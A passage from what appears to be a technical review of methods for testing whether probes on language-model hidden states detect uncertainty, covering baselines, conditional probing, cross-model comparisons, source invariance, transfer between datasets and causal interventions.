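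Shuffling labels within groups serves the same purpose. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on hidden states from different positions, whose success rates differed. A probe could have predicted success from the position alone. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled within each position, which kept each position's success rate the same. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Researchers could also shuffle labels within topics.

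When several features contribute to uncertainty, Walker and colleagues suggest holding each one fixed in turn. Bang and colleagues varied people's uncertainty about a direction of motion by weakening the motion and by moving its direction closer to the boundary between two categories. Brain activity followed the uncertainty even when either feature was held constant, so it did not reflect motion strength alone or distance from the boundary alone.

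The strictest form of matching pairs a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so both have the same topic, rarity and difficulty. The researcher samples several answers to each question, keeps the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, and counts how often the probe scores the right answer in a pair higher. This test works only on hidden states from after the model has begun to answer, because the hidden state at the end of the question is the same for every sample.

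### Conditional probing

Matching becomes impractical when there are many rivals. The alternative is to give the rivals to the probe and measure what the hidden state adds. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on baseline features $B$ alone and another on $B$ together with the hidden state $h$. The difference between their losses on new data estimates the conditional usable information about the label $s$:

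$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to s \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(s \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(s \mid B, h)$$

As before, $\mathcal{V}$ is the family of permitted probes. This is the practical counterpart of the numerator of conditional sensitivity.

Many studies instead train one probe on the baseline and one on the hidden state, and subtract the first score from the second. This can hide a real signal. Suppose the baseline provides 0.28 bits of information about the label, the hidden state 0.15 and both together 0.40. Subtraction gives −0.13 bits, suggesting that the hidden state adds nothing to the baseline. Conditional probing gives 0.12 bits, because the hidden state helps on questions where the baseline fails. In ELMo's second layer, Hewitt and colleagues found 0.16 bits of information about parts of speech by subtraction and 0.20 by conditional probing.

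To build the combined probe, Kirin at first compressed 24,576 hidden-state features together with a few simple features, using a method that keeps the main directions of variation. In one test, the simple features kept only 0.011% of the weight, so the combined probe was in effect a hidden-state probe. Compressing only the hidden states and adding the simple features afterwards solved the problem.

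The baseline also has to be strong. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) trained a predictor on each of five kinds of information that do not require hidden states: which answer the model gave, its length and format, its text, the prompt, and a group of signals that included token probabilities and agreement across repeated samples. They merged the predictions, then tested what a hidden-state probe added. One task was to recall a cybersecurity identifier from a description, and an answer counted as an error when the identifier did not exist. The other task was multiple choice. The figures are AUROCs for detecting errors.

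| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

The probe that scored highest on its own added the least to its baseline. On the recall task, the baseline used only the identifier and predicted Qwen's errors with an AUROC of 0.983, which left almost no room for improvement. The baseline's task was easier because the same identifiers could appear in both the training and test sets.

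The gains also depended on what the baseline left out. Llama tends to explain its multiple-choice answers, and when Li and colleagues gave the baseline the full explanation, the gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039. Removing the token probabilities and sample agreement from the baseline made the gain larger, although the combined predictor became worse. A large gain may therefore reflect a weak baseline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* says that probing studies usually omit even a simple baseline built from the question's year, subject, length and keywords.

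### Partitioning the explained variance

If the label is a quantity, such as semantic entropy, researchers can divide the variance that the predictors explain. They fit one model on the baseline, one on the hidden state and one on both. The parts are

$$\text{unique to } h = R^2_{B,h} - R^2_B$$

$$\text{shared} = R^2_h + R^2_B - R^2_{B,h}$$

Suppose R-squared is 0.30 for the hidden state, 0.25 for a difficulty rating and 0.35 for both. The hidden state uniquely explains 0.10 of the variance, the rating uniquely explains 0.05, and 0.20 is shared. We can't tell from these numbers how to interpret the shared part, because if hard questions make the model uncertain, even a good uncertainty signal will share variance with difficulty.

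The unique part isn't a safe minimum either, because the rating may be a poor measure of difficulty. Suppose true difficulty explains 30% of the variance in the label and the probe detects only true difficulty. If the researcher's rating has a correlation of 0.7 with true difficulty, it explains only 0.30 × 0.49, or about 15%, of the variance in the label. The other 15% is also due to difficulty, but the hidden state seems to add it beyond difficulty.

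A drop in the probe's AUROC gain from 0.20 to 0.05 after adding difficulty to the baseline doesn't mean that three quarters of the probe's information was about difficulty, because AUROCs aren't additive.

### Difficulty in a looped model

Kirin applied most of these controls to one signal. The looped model, Ouro-RLTT, answered logic questions about whether a statement was true, false or unknown given some facts and rules. A probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning, in responses that had not yet stated an answer, reached the AUROC of 0.758 reported earlier, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of those tokens.

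The obvious alternative explanation was proof depth, meaning how many times the model had to apply a rule. Proof depth and prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.686. Adding the hidden states to a baseline of proof depth, prompt length and token probabilities raised the AUROC by 0.073 (95% interval −0.014 to 0.162).

Kirin had run this check after seeing the main result, so Kirin ran a new test on 1,164 harder questions with the analysis fixed in advance. The baseline included six facts about each question: the prompt's length, the proof's depth, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option was correct. The correct option is an unusual control because it would not be known for a new question, but Kirin included it because the hidden states contained this information. In the first set of questions, when the model's final answer was wrong, a probe on the same 48 tokens identified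 the correct option 70% of the time and the option the model later chose only 17% of the time.

| Questions and baseline | Baseline | Hidden states | Both | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set, token probabilities | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
| Second set, token probabilities | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Second set, token probabilities and question facts | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |

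The hidden states add about 0.05 when the baseline includes the question facts. The first two rows used the faulty combined probe, so the method changed as well as the baseline. The last result is also sensitive to how the questions were split into folds. That split depended on how the computer broke ties, and the interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 random tie orders.

Pairs of answers to the same question gave a clearer result. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, with an interval from 64% to 83%. Using the token probabilities and question facts instead gave 52%. The probe scored the right answer higher in 71% of all 237 pairs in the second set and 68% of 209 pairs in the first. Difficulty can't explain this, because both answers in a pair respond to the same question.

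The probe had found something else that differs between answers. The wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner in 78% of the 237 pairs, and in those pairs the probe picked the right answer 76% of the time. In the other 52 pairs, it was right 52% of the time, about chance. Kirin suggests that the model may be rushing towards a wrong answer and that the probe detects this. A person can rush without being unsure, so this is weak evidence for an uncertainty signal.

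A simple classifier without access to hidden states, using only the words and letter sequences in the prompt and the 48 tokens, still picked the right answer in 75% of the same 73 pairs. A fine-tuned language model called DeBERTa did so in 72%. The probe chose correctly in 53% of 253 pairs on school mathematics problems, and in 57% of 102 pairs on a sibling of the looped model. Both intervals include chance but are also consistent with a modest effect. The study thus shows a signal beyond difficulty on one task and in one model, and most of that signal is also available from the text.

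### Predicting one model's errors from another's hidden states

If a probe detects only general difficulty or topic, it should work about as well when trained on a different model's hidden states. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues tested this in *Masked by Consensus* (2026) with Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They gave each question to all three models, then trained probes to predict whether one model would answer correctly. The probes used either that model's own hidden states at the end of the question or another model's.

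On full test sets, a model's own hidden states had no reliable advantage. In a comparison that added a larger Qwen model, the average difference in AUROC on trivia was +0.018 for Gemma, zero for Llama and −0.010 for Qwen 2.5. This does not rule out a model-specific signal, because any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A signal of Llama's own chances of being right would therefore also predict Gemma's success fairly well.

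Ashuach and colleagues then scored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. For factual questions, a model's own hidden states now did better than another model's in all nine combinations of model and dataset. This advantage was absent in early layers and grew with depth, which would fit a signal from the model's attempt to recall the fact. There was no advantage for mathematics, and on one set of school problems the other models' hidden states usually did better.

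The advantage on factual questions is small. For Gemma on trivia, the published differences imply AUROCs of about 0.53 with its own hidden states and 0.50 with the best competitor's, averaged over layers. Testing only on questions where the models disagree also handicaps the competitor. If Llama's hidden states signal whether Llama will succeed, a probe will learn to use that signal, because it usually predicts Gemma's success too. But when the models disagree, the signal predicts the wrong outcome for Gemma. The probe on Gemma's hidden states could then score higher even if those states held no information specific to Gemma. A conditional probe on the full test set would avoid this by measuring how much Gemma's hidden states add to Llama's.

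A similar test on models that process images found no clear advantage for a model's own hidden states over those of other models. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) tried to predict how image conditions would affect each model's accuracy before it solved any question. For GLM-4.6V-Flash, probes on its own hidden states predicted the model-specific part of its accuracy with a partial correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.35 and 0.33 for probes on two other models' hidden states. The interval for the difference between 0.44 and 0.35 ran from −0.11 to 0.28. With about 70 image conditions per fold, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

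### When the answer already contains the signal

Token probabilities might also explain a probe's success, and they can be informative even when the model's written answers are not. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3 0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and the other half differed from a valid conclusion by one change of meaning. The model answered YES every time. A linear probe on the model's hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 when tested on logical structures that were not in the probe's training data.

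This seems like a striking case of knowledge that the model does not express. But the final layer also gives a logit for each possible answer. Let the margin be

$$m = z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}}$$

The model answers YES when the margin $m$ is above zero. The margin was positive for all conclusions, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model always answered YES. Yet the margin alone, with no training, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. For example, if invalid conclusions had margins around 2 and valid ones around 4, the model would always answer YES, but a threshold of 3 would separate them.

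Villuri and colleagues fitted such a threshold, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt similarly raised accuracy to 82%. The examples moved the average margin almost exactly to zero but barely changed the margin's AUROC, which went from 0.880 to 0.893. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and option order, accuracy fell steadily as the margins moved away from zero (Spearman correlation −0.93).

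The badly calibrated readout also makes output probability a misleading measure of uncertainty. A conclusion with a margin of 2.93, the fitted threshold, is as close to undecided as the ranking allows. But softmax gives YES 95% of the probability shared by the two answers, which makes the model look confident.

The study distinguishes three explanations for answers at chance.

| Explanation | Margin | Probe | Possible repair |
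|---|---|---|---|
| Badly calibrated readout | Ranks well | Ranks well | Move the threshold |
| Concealed information | Near chance | Ranks well | Use the hidden states |
| No detectable information | Near chance | Near chance | None |

Most of the gap in the small Qwen model came from calibration. The probe's advantage over the margin was 0.076 in that model but only 0.010 and 0.008 in the 4B and 8B versions. Another task required the models to track an ant's moves across a grid. For long paths, the 0.6B model's probe and margin were both close to chance, at 0.58 and 0.54. For short paths, the probe scored 0.70 and the margin 0.59, so hidden states sometimes contain information that is lost in the output.

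Even the probe's score of 0.964 overstates how much logic it detected. In a related test, the AUROC was 0.962 with the full prompt and still 0.817 without the premises, because some altered conclusions sound implausible on their own. When the alteration only swapped who did what, using the same words, the AUROC was 0.915 with the full prompt and 0.592 without the premises. These swapped sentences are better evidence that the hidden states reflect the premises.

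When the models wrote their own conclusions instead of judging given ones, the results no longer favored the probes. Ten features of the visible answer, such as length and format, predicted correctness in the 4B model with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for hidden states. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which a reader could easily spot. Before the answer began, four measures of difficulty predicted correctness better than every hidden-state probe.

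All these labels concern whether a conclusion is right, so the study doesn't directly measure uncertainty, but its comparison also applies to uncertainty probes. A probe that outperforms a model's written answers may only be correcting a misplaced threshold, so it should also have to outperform the logits.

### Fixed text and the lack of neural noise

Brain studies can hold the image fixed and test whether the remaining variation in neural activity predicts behaviour. As noted earlier, a language model's hidden state at the end of a question has no such variation, because the text determines it. The formula for conditional sensitivity shows what goes wrong when the question itself is the feature held fixed:

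$$\frac{I(s;h \mid \text{question})}{H(s \mid \text{question})}$$

If $s$ is the model's uncertainty at that point, it doesn't vary either, and the ratio is 0/0. If $s$ is the correctness of a sampled answer, it can vary, but the hidden state contains no information about which sample will be right, so the ratio is 0. Neither result is evidence against the probe, because there is nothing to compare.

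The same obstacle affects a subtler analysis. Walker and colleagues describe work by McGuire and colleagues, who calculated an ideal observer's uncertainty, subtracted its effect from brain activity and found that the remainder still correlated with behaviour. The remainder can come from internal noise in a brain, but in a language model's hidden state before the answer, it must come from features of the text that the calculation left out.

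Researchers therefore have to create variation, and most ways of doing so change the input. Sampled answers differ only because the model chose different tokens, which then become part of the text it processes. This is why text classifiers could compete with Kirin's probe on pairs of answers. Reordering the options keeps the facts and the difficulty the same, but models can favour options in certain positions. In Villuri and colleagues' tests with arbitrary letters as answers, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 under one option order, so its ranking was almost perfectly reversed. Paraphrases also preserve the topic and the fact, but a clearer wording may reduce the uncertainty.

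These methods still rule out explanations based on factors that stay constant across paraphrases, such as topic and rarity. But if a probe's score and the spread of a model's answers rise and fall together across paraphrases, differences in wording could explain the correlation.

Giving different models the same question comes closest to repeating a stimulus. When Gemma and Llama receive the same question and only one answers correctly, the question's text does not explain the difference. Sibling models could be especially useful because one probe may work on all of them. Kirin trained probes to rank finished answers on one looped model and applied them unchanged to two siblings, where their accuracy was within 0.028 of that of probes trained on those siblings. However, two checkpoints are not equivalent to two trials of one brain, because a difference between them may reflect what each learned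 rather than a passing state.

The 2026 sense of specificity, which divides by the entropy of the activity, also needs adapting. A whole hidden state usually identifies which question produced it, so with 1,000 different questions its entropy is about 10 bits. If uncertainty is equally likely to be high or low, specificity cannot exceed 0.1, and with a million questions the maximum falls to 0.05. The figure therefore depends more on the size of the question set than on the model.

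It makes more sense to apply the measure to a direction or to a subspace of a few directions. For a single direction, the researcher projects each hidden state onto it and calculates how much of the variation in the projections uncertainty explains. Suppose the projection averages 0 when the model is certain and 2 when it is uncertain, each half the time, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The total variance is 2, and uncertainty explains 1 of that, or 50%. If topic explains a further 30%, the direction has mixed selectivity, and in Pohl and colleagues' terms it is specific only to the combination of uncertainty and topic. The researcher should measure these shares on questions not used in training, since training selected the direction for its fit to the label.

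### Confound or part of the uncertainty

Researchers can treat output probability as an alternative explanation for a probe's success or as one form of uncertainty, and this choice can change whether they conclude that the probe detects uncertainty. For example, a probe that perfectly recovered the entropy of the next token would fail a test that holds this entropy fixed, even though this entropy is the clearest case of uncertainty that a language model represents.

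The argument for counting output probability as part of the model's uncertainty is causal. A model that is unsure of a birth year should spread its probability over several years. Output probability is then an effect of the uncertainty, so controlling for it also removes evidence of the uncertainty. A probe's agreement with output probability is therefore no reason to reject the probe, just as we wouldn't reject a measure of a person's doubt because it agreed with their bets.

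The control can also be circular. Semantic entropy is a property of the distribution over complete answers, so a baseline that contained the whole distribution would contain the label, and no hidden state could add anything. Kirin reports a similar result with correctness as the label. The early probe had the advantage of being available before all four answers to a question were complete. Once they were complete, adding the probe to a baseline that included their agreement did not measurably improve the choice of which answers to accept.

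However, output probability depends on more than doubt about the facts. It also depends on wording, temperature and the kind of offset that made the small Qwen model always answer YES. A probe on a late layer may also detect only what the final layer needs to compute the next token. People who say that a model "knows more than it shows" usually mean something beyond the output, so the logits are the right baseline for testing their claim.

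Whether to control for output probability should depend on the claim being tested. Researchers who claim only that hidden states carry information about uncertainty need not control for it, but those who claim a separate signal must, using the token probabilities available at the position where the probe reads the hidden state. The same choice arises in studies of stated confidence and of declining to answer, where researchers test whether an internal signal predicts the behaviour beyond output probability. Reporting the probe's score with and without the control lets readers judge either claim, provided that the baseline uses the logits and not just the answer the model wrote.

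## Testing invariance across sources and subjects of uncertainty

An invariance test reverses the specificity test by holding the uncertainty fixed and changing its source. A model may be unsure of one birth year because the person is obscure and equally unsure of another because two documents disagree. A readout of uncertainty should have the same value in both cases.

### Uncertainty or its cause

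Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024), in *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*, describe a pedestrian deciding whether to cross a road as a car approaches. The pedestrian is less certain of the car's speed in the dark. If a group of neurons is more active on dark nights, its activity might encode uncertainty about the speed, or it might encode only the darkness, which other neurons then convert into a level of caution. An experimenter who varies only the lighting can decode uncertainty from the neurons in either case. Lippl and colleagues call this problem representational indeterminacy. Similarly, a probe could decode a language model's uncertainty from activity that encodes only how familiar a name is.

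Keeping the cause of uncertainty constant doesn't fully solve the problem. In the experiment by Walker, Cotton and colleagues, a monkey's estimate of the contrast could vary from trial to trial even when the image stayed the same, and the neurons might encode that estimate rather than uncertainty.

The proposed remedy is to test for source invariance, using several causes of uncertainty. If the pedestrian is equally unsure of the car's speed on a dark, dry night and a lighter, rainy one, the activity should be the same on both. Ideally, an experimenter could not tell from the activity whether darkness or rain caused the uncertainty.

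Cross-decoding is one way to test this. The experimenter trains a decoder on neural responses to images that vary in contrast, to predict how often the subject makes errors, and then applies it to responses to images that are hard to see because they are dark. The neurons probably encode uncertainty if the decoder's predictions agree across the two sets for images that leave the subject equally uncertain, or contrast if they agree for images of equal contrast.

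Source invariance is a matter of degree. A signal might represent uncertainty in the same way whether it comes from darkness or fog, but not when it comes from the car's distance. No particular number of sources is enough, but the evidence is stronger when the sources have little else in common. Such evidence is still scarce for brains. Lippl and colleagues cite one experiment, by Hénaff and colleagues (2020), that demonstrated source invariance in the visual cortex of macaques. It included no behavioural task, so it could not show whether the animals used the signal.

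### Uncertainty about what

A signal that responds to every source of uncertainty might still reflect only a general reaction to being unsure. A pedestrian who is unsure of anything may become tense, and tension itself affects the brain. Lippl and colleagues therefore also require feature specificity, which means that uncertainty about the car's speed must be readable separately from uncertainty about its distance.

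A signal that represents uncertainty about one subject should stay the same when the cause of that uncertainty changes, but not when the subject changes. If a probe trained on birth years fails on capital cities, the model may have separate signals for the two subjects, which feature specificity allows. If the probe fails on birth years that are uncertain for a new reason, that is evidence against the claim that it detects uncertainty about birth years.

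Most comparisons between datasets can't distinguish these cases. Going from trivia to school mathematics, for example, changes at once the subject, the reason the model fails and often the form of the answer.

Feature specificity is also hard to test when each prompt asks only one question, because a signal of uncertainty about anything in the prompt would always match uncertainty about that question. A better prompt would ask for a person's birth year and nationality when the model is certain of only one of them. A readout for the birth year should then vary with uncertainty about the year but not with uncertainty about the nationality.

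### A design for language models

Researchers could vary the source of uncertainty while always asking for a year of birth.

| Source | Uncertain question | Matched question with little uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown fact | When was the wrestler Yokozuna born? | When was Albert Einstein born? |
| Ambiguous wording | When was President George Bush born? | When was President George H. W. Bush born? |
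| Conflicting context | Two supplied biographies give 1951 and 1958 | Both biographies give 1951 |
| Hard calculation | A man was 12,345 days old on 3 May 1990. In what year was he born? | A man turned 30 on 3 May 1990. In what year was he born? |

They could then combine each source with other subjects (such as capital cities), formats (such as multiple choice) and languages. The label has to mean the same thing in every combination. Semantic entropy is a better label than correctness, which changes meaning when a question has more than one right answer, as when two different years are correct for President George Bush. Translated questions need new labels, since a model may know a fact in one language but not in another.

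The researchers train a probe in one cell and test it in the others. The hypothetical AUROCs below are for a probe trained on unknown birth years.

| What the probe reads | Unknown birth years | Conflicting birth years | Unknown capitals | Conflicting capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about birth years | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Uncertainty in general | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
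| Missing knowledge | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| A peculiarity of the training questions | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Only the pattern in the first row fits both source invariance and feature specificity. The model could still use a general signal, as in the second row, for example to decide whether to answer. The third row is like the case of neurons that encode darkness, because the probe tracks one cause of uncertainty and misses another.

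A probe's low score in a new condition means little unless a probe trained in that condition does well. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that a direction trained on trivia questions predicted success on other factual datasets better than their baselines did, but was near chance on the mathematics problems of GSM8K. None of the methods they compared predicted success on GSM8K well. The models may hold a different signal for arithmetic, or they may have held no signal at the end of the question, where the probe was applied.

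High AUROCs in every cell can also mislead, because each one compares questions only within its cell. Suppose a readout averages 1 for certain answers and 3 for uncertain ones when the model answers from memory, but 5 and 7 when the prompt contains two biographies. Both AUROCs could be high, yet the readout would average higher for certain answers based on the biographies than for uncertain answers from memory. So researchers should also compare the readout's values on questions from different cells that have the same semantic entropy.

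### Transfer between datasets

Nobody seems to have tested every combination of source and subject, but several studies have trained probes on one dataset and tested them on others. Orgad and colleagues did this with ten datasets. In Mistral 7B Instruct, most of the transferred probes predicted errors better than chance, but they rarely beat a simple baseline, the lowest logit among the answer's tokens. The probes that did beat it had mostly been transferred between tasks that need similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions or different tests of common sense. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several signals of truthfulness, each tied to a skill.

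Their scoring favoured transfer because they counted an AUROC of 0.2 as 0.8, to allow for signals that reverse between datasets. But a readout that is high for errors in one dataset and low in another is not invariant. On the other hand, they compared probes with the baseline by subtraction instead of conditional probing, so they may have missed information that the probes added.

Programming tasks show a milder version of the same pattern. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that probes transferred between benchmarks and programming domains, though usually with some loss of performance, and that adapting a probe to its task remained the most reliable approach.

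*From Signals to Transfer* separates the effect of the dataset from that of the question format. It uses seven datasets in three formats: short answer, yes-or-no and multiple choice. The researchers trained linear probes on 19 kinds of internal signal to predict whether the model's answer was correct. The table gives the probes' average AUROCs for some of these signals in Qwen3 8B.

| Signal | New dataset, same format | New dataset, different format |
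|---|---|---|
| Attention to the prompt relative to the response | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Hidden states averaged over layers and tokens | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Last layer's hidden state at the last token | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.64 | 0.59 |

The attention signal performed best when the format stayed the same, but was close to chance when the format changed. Testing only on new sets of short-answer questions would have made this signal appear to transfer well.

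Internal variance transferred with almost no loss. It consists of three numbers: two measures of how much the hidden states differ between layers, and the average entropy of the next token. A probe on these has only three weights, compared with thousands for a probe on a whole hidden state, so it can learn few of a dataset's peculiarities. More flexible probes, such as small neural networks, generally transferred worse than linear ones. Which signal transfers best is less certain, because the ranking changed considerably in Gemma 3 12B.

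A probe with few weights can still be unstable. A probe on a single number learns only whether high values go with right or wrong answers and where to put the threshold. When the researchers trained such probes on different datasets, some probes ranked the same test answers in nearly opposite orders. A probe on entropy alone had an average AUROC of 0.42 on new formats, which is below chance, so the relationship it had learned was often reversed in those formats.

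The study's hardest test used long texts about subjects such as films, cities and inventions. The researchers trained probes on all seven datasets together, then used them to predict which individual claims in the texts were true. They averaged the AUROCs over eight subject areas.

| Method | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last hidden state | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
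| Probe on internal variance | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Entropy, with no training | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

Internal variance includes entropy, and entropy alone did at least as well, so most of the signal that carried over to long texts may have been available from the output probabilities. The signal can also come from a model that did not write the text. When the smaller Qwen3 4B processed claims written by Qwen3 8B, a probe on the smaller model's internal variance had an average AUROC of 0.69. Both probes may have been responding to how plausible the claims were, a property of the text, rather than to the uncertainty of the model that wrote them.

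### Missing knowledge and ambiguity

These experiments changed datasets and formats without controlling why the model was uncertain. Ahdritz and colleagues (2024) separated two causes by comparing a small model with a much larger one. If the small model is unsure of the next token but the larger one is confident, the small model probably lacks knowledge. If both are unsure, the text probably allows several plausible next tokens. Linear probes on the small model's hidden states predicted which case applied, and probes trained on one kind of text also worked on others. This suggests that hidden states distinguish the two causes, at least for next-token uncertainty.

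*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* tested whether probes trained on ambiguity transfer to missing knowledge. It trained probes to recognise questions that human annotators had marked as ambiguous, then used them to predict whether three models would answer hard science questions correctly. When the probes read the hidden state after the answer, their average AUROC was 0.55, compared with 0.65 for probes trained to predict correctness on easy science and common-sense questions.

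This may be evidence for separate signals, but the ambiguity probe's training data differed from the test in more than the cause of uncertainty. The ambiguous questions came from a set based on Wikipedia, while the test questions were multiple choice. The ambiguity label also described the question, while the test was about whether the model's answer was right. These differences gave the ambiguity probe more reasons to fail than the probe it was compared with.

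Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, looked directly for the sources of uncertainty in a model's hidden states. They wrote pairs of similar prompts in which only one prompt created a certain kind of uncertainty, without naming it. They then translated the difference between the two hidden states into vocabulary, using an estimate of how changes at one layer affect the model's later output. The differences translated into words such as "ambiguous" for ambiguity, "controversial" for conflicting evidence and "unable" for missing information. The hidden state as a whole therefore carries information about the source of uncertainty, although a single direction within it could still be invariant across sources.

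One method uses lists of words for doubt and certainty to build four directions, one for each of three sources of uncertainty and one for general uncertainty. Its combined score required no correctness labels and transferred between reasoning benchmarks more reliably than trained estimators did. These results don't show whether the model has four uncertainty signals or one, because the method makes the four directions perpendicular by construction. The combined score also multiplies the reading from these directions by the average next-token entropy, which may account for some of the transfer.

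### Artificially induced uncertainty

A researcher can also create uncertainty by interfering with the model. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* describes this as a way to train probes when a model already answers nearly all the available questions correctly. The paper examines whether a probe trained on induced uncertainty detects real uncertainty, which is also a test of source invariance.

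They made a model fail on easy questions either by dropout, which here means randomly disabling parts of the attention layers, or by unlearning, which means training the model to do worse on a set of science questions it could already answer. They then trained probes on the altered model's hidden states for 1,000 easy questions and applied them to the original model on two sets of hard questions. Using three models and hidden states from before and after the answer, they made twelve comparisons with an ordinary probe.

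The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Dropout improved the score in eleven of the twelve comparisons, and unlearning improved it in ten. For Llama 3.1 8B on the graduate-level questions of GPQA, with the hidden state after the answer, dropout reduced the Brier score from 0.49 to 0.23 and the ECE from 0.55 to 0.18.

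However, the probes did not get better at ranking answers. In that example, the AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.62. Across all twelve comparisons, the AUROC averaged 0.59 both for ordinary probes and for those trained with dropout, and unlearning raised it in only four.

A probe can improve its calibration on hard questions without detecting uncertainty. The ordinary probe learned from questions that the model nearly always answered correctly, so it tended to predict success. Dropout caused more failures in the training data, so the probe trained with it predicted lower probabilities of success, which were better calibrated on a difficult test. Llama answered about 25% of the GPQA questions correctly. Predicting 25% for every question would give a Brier score of 0.19, better than any of the probes, but an AUROC of only 0.5.

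The study takes a similar view of the practical benefit, comparing its methods to recalibration after training. But it also treats the improved calibration as a sign that artificial uncertainty resembles real uncertainty. The AUROCs support this only weakly. Some probes trained on induced failures distinguish real errors from correct answers better than chance, but ordinary probes do so about equally well.

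### When failed transfer is misleading

Someone who believes that models represent their uncertainty can reply that a probe's failure to transfer does not refute this. A brain might have separate signals for uncertainty about what it sees and what it remembers, and we would still call each a representation of uncertainty. Masset and colleagues found a signal in rats that was common to smell and sound, but a signal limited to one kind of uncertainty could still support the claim that a model represents that kind.

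A probe may also transfer poorly even when the hidden state contains a general signal of uncertainty. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers. The first is a general signal that separates uncertain from certain questions with an AUROC of 0.76 in every dataset. The second is a cue, such as the obscurity of a name, that has an AUROC of 0.92 on trivia but works nowhere else. If their random variation is independent and normally distributed, the best linear probe for trivia gives the cue twice the weight of the general signal and reaches an AUROC of 0.94. On a dataset where the cue is pure noise, the same probe drops to 0.62, although the general signal alone would score 0.76.

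The choice of layer can have a similar effect. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. The probes were nearly perfect on simple facts from layer 4 onwards. But when the test statements contained a negation, probes from layers 4 to 10 had AUROCs near 0, labelling true statements false and false ones true. Probes from the middle layers generalised well. A researcher who chose an early layer for its high score on simple facts would have wrongly concluded that the model had no common signal.

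There is also evidence for a broad direction of this kind. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) cites Marks and Tegmark (2024), who found a direction for truth that generalised across domains of fact. However, the truth of a statement is not the same as a model's uncertainty, and generalising between kinds of fact is easier than generalising from facts to calculations.

Failed transfer is more informative when a probe has been trained on several sources of uncertainty at once. A researcher could train a probe on unknown facts, ambiguous wording and conflicting documents, then test it on hard calculations. A cue that works for only one of the training sources will get less weight, so the probe is more likely to rely on what the sources share. Repeating this with each source left out in turn would give a fair chance of detecting a general signal. If the probe still fails on the omitted source,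 while a probe trained on that source succeeds, a common linear signal becomes much less likely.

If researchers can blame every failure on the probe or explain it by another specialised signal, no result could count against the claim. They can avoid this by stating the claim's scope before the test. A probe that works for unknown birth years, capitals and film casts, but not for arithmetic, could support a claim about uncertainty in recalling facts. Even then, researchers would need to vary the source of the uncertainty, because a probe that detected only how familiar the names are would also work on all three subjects.

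## Testing whether the signal shapes stated confidence

A readout can be sensitive, specific and invariant even if the model never uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy found that probes can recover linguistic properties that a network does not need for its task. In the same year, Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which removes a property from the hidden states and measures how much the network's predictions change. They found that how easily a probe recovered a property was a poor predictor of how much removing it changed the network's predictions.

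To show that a model uses an uncertainty signal, researchers need a behaviour that the signal should affect. Stated confidence is an obvious candidate, since the model could use the signal to answer a question about how sure it is. Researchers can test this by changing the signal and checking whether the model's stated confidence in the same answer changes.

### Five interventions

| Intervention | What the researcher does | What an effect shows | How it can mislead |
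|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Adds a vector to a hidden state | The direction can influence the behaviour | The model may never rely on that direction by itself |
| Patching | Corrupts the input, then restores one hidden state | That state carries enough information to bring the behaviour back | The state may carry several features |
| Ablation | Replaces a hidden state with an average | The model needs something in that state | A backup elsewhere can hide the need |
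| Swapping | Inserts the hidden state from another question | The behaviour follows the donor | Everything else in the donor's state comes along |
| Blocking attention | Stops one position from attending to another | Information travels by that route | It may already have travelled in an earlier layer |

In steering, the vector is usually the average hidden state on high-confidence trials minus the average on low-confidence trials. Patching has its own measure of success:

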